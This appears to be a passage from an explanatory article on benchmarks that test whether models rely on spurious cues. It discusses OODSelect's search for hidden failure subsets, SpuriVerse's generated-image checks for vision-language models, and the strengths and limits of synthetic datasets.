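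The right view depends on what the benchmark is for. To estimate typical performance, a benchmark should include harmless shifts in proportion to how often they occur. To find out whether a model relies on a cue, the benchmark needs cases where the cue misleads. The article from Stanford HAI gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could score well on most hospital data and miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

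### Failures hidden in the average

In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for these cases inside existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy on familiar data. They chose the subset using one set of models and measured the correlation on others, so that the result would not only reflect quirks of the models used in the search.

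For X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation over all 71,433 test images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), it was −0.60. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered 47% of CivilComments and 25% of the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, but only 6% of PACS.

A strong overall trend can coexist with such a large subset because accuracy on the remaining examples can improve faster. If a better model is one point less accurate on the 77%, its overall accuracy is still higher as long as it gains more than about 3.3 points on the other 23%. The result is also limited because a correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, and a decline of one or two points would matter much less than a decline of twenty.

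Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the subsets were simply hard or mislabelled images by selecting the most frequently misclassified examples. The correlation on those examples was weak rather than negative. This control also limits the recommendation to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, because a test set full of wrong labels would meet that criterion too.

The X-ray subset is not just one class, since 39% of its images had no finding, compared with 38% overall. This counts against another possible explanation for the X-ray result, that better models label more images healthy and so do worse on those with a finding.

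The method selects images on which better models do worse, but it does not establish why. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tend to show centred bobcats in daylight. The models may rely on daylight as a cue, but nobody tested this by changing the lighting while keeping the animal the same.

### SpuriVerse: from real errors to generated checks

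Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, take that further step for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models learn from enormous collections of pictures and text, so researchers cannot set the correlations in the training data or even list them. Yang and colleagues started from the models' mistakes and used generated images to test what caused them:

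1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answered incorrectly, out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about real images.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation and named the likely cue. Human annotators agreed in 194 cases and refined the descriptions.
3. GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions for each question, with the same correct answer but only one with the cue.
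4. Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 points or more less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 cues. For example, when a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day, a model predicts that it is raining. Each cue comes with the original image and ten generated images that contain the cue.

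Some cues could pass the final step by chance. With ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point difference is only three pictures. A model that was right half the time on both kinds would show a difference that large in about 13% of cases. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would show it in about 35% of cases. Since 64% of the questions passed, most of the effect is probably real, but a few of the 124 cues may be false alarms.

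Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows a selection, with accuracy on the original images, generated images with the cue, and random questions from the same sources. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original images (%) | Generated, with cue (%) | Random questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.90 | 42.58 | 73.06 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10 | 42.90 | 78.79 |
| o4-mini | 33.06 | 51.45 | 82.02 |
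| o3 | 29.03 | 50.00 | 85.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 37.42 | 78.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.16 | 34.60 | 80.56 |
| GPT-4o | 15.32 | 47.02 | 82.74 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images. GPT-4o's score means little, because only questions it got wrong were selected. For the others, a score below chance suggests that something in the image leads them to a particular wrong answer, since difficulty alone would leave their scores near chance. But the comparison with random questions exaggerates the effect of the cue. GPT-4o answered most questions in the source datasets correctly, so a random sample is easier in many ways. A fairer comparison would use other questions that GPT-4o got wrong for reasons unrelated to a cue.

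These are models from 2025 or earlier, and the scores should not be read as a description of current systems.

Warning the models about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%, and a small Qwen model's from 38% to 52%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less.

Fine-tuning had larger effects. Yang and colleagues trained two small models on the generated images for 70% of the cues and tested them on other cues. Llama's accuracy on the original images rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen's from 35.2% to 78.4%. But on random questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 56.8%, and Qwen's from 81.2% to 67.2%.

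They conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features, and that ordinary performance suffers because it partly depends on shortcuts. But the models may instead have learned a new shortcut. The most obvious answer was wrong in every generated training image, so a model could learn to reject whatever the conspicuous feature suggests. That rule would work on new cues of the same kind but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced the drop in ordinary performance, with Llama scoring 71.2% on the original images and 64.7% on random questions. Training on equal numbers of generated images with and without the cue would be a better test, because always avoiding the obvious answer would no longer help.

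### What generated data makes possible

SpuriVerse shows why it helps to know the cue. Annotators approved 194 explanations for real errors, but about a third of these explanations later failed a test with generated images. Someone who studies only collected photographs has no such test and must judge explanations by how plausible they look.

Researchers can also vary the strength of a generated cue. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) linked the colour of buses and trucks to their class. Strengthening the link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% in the biased setting but lowered the detection score for trucks on unbiased data by 21%.

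Synthetic benchmarks also make it easier to repeat measurements. If the worst group in NICO++ has 15 test images, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of about 12 points. A script could produce 5,000 examples for the same group and bring the standard error below one point. A script can also repeat an example with only the cue changed, as Synthia's Melody does with its wave shapes.

### Objections to generated data

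A benchmark's designer chooses the cue, and may choose one that rarely occurs in real applications. The designer also chooses the number and type of training environments, which can greatly change how well the same methods score. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour in the new environment was correlated with the label in the same direction as in most of the others, standard methods still did far worse on the reversed environment. When the correlation ran in the opposite direction, the gap was much smaller.

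The best reply is to take the cues from real failures, as SpuriVerse does. This widens the range of cues considerably, but still limits it to those that GPT-4o can name and Stable Diffusion can draw. For example, only two of the 124 cues concern spatial relationships, and it is unclear whether errors from such cues are rare or the procedure misses them.

Simple content is a more serious problem when the goal is to predict performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 models. The algorithms worked on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier studies had used, but did not work well on natural shifts. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute the higher scores on their generated images to the images' lower complexity.

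Simple datasets are mainly useful for testing explanations, which can hold across benchmarks even when the exact numbers do not. On SpurAudio, for example, mismatched backgrounds hurt both a small network and a large pretrained encoder, although their error rates were very different. A dataset with a known cue is a reasonable place to test the claim that a method stops networks from using such a cue. If the method fails there, the result counts against the claim for that kind of shift, but the method may still help with another kind.

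Developers can also unintentionally tune a method to the way a benchmark is built. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that locates the main object in each training image and uses an image generator to repaint the background four times, then tests it on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++. The cue in all three is the object's surroundings, so success on them would be weak evidence that the method works on CelebA, where the cue is part of the person.

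Here a script that generates data has an advantage over a fixed collection, because the cue is easy to change. Citybirds makes a mild change of this kind by putting new backgrounds behind the same birds. In a stricter test, developers would finalize a method using one cue, and someone else would then generate data with another. Synthia's Melody already has the features this test needs. A team could tune its method on melodies where timbre follows the key, and an outside evaluator could test it on melodies that grow louder in major keys and quieter in minor ones.
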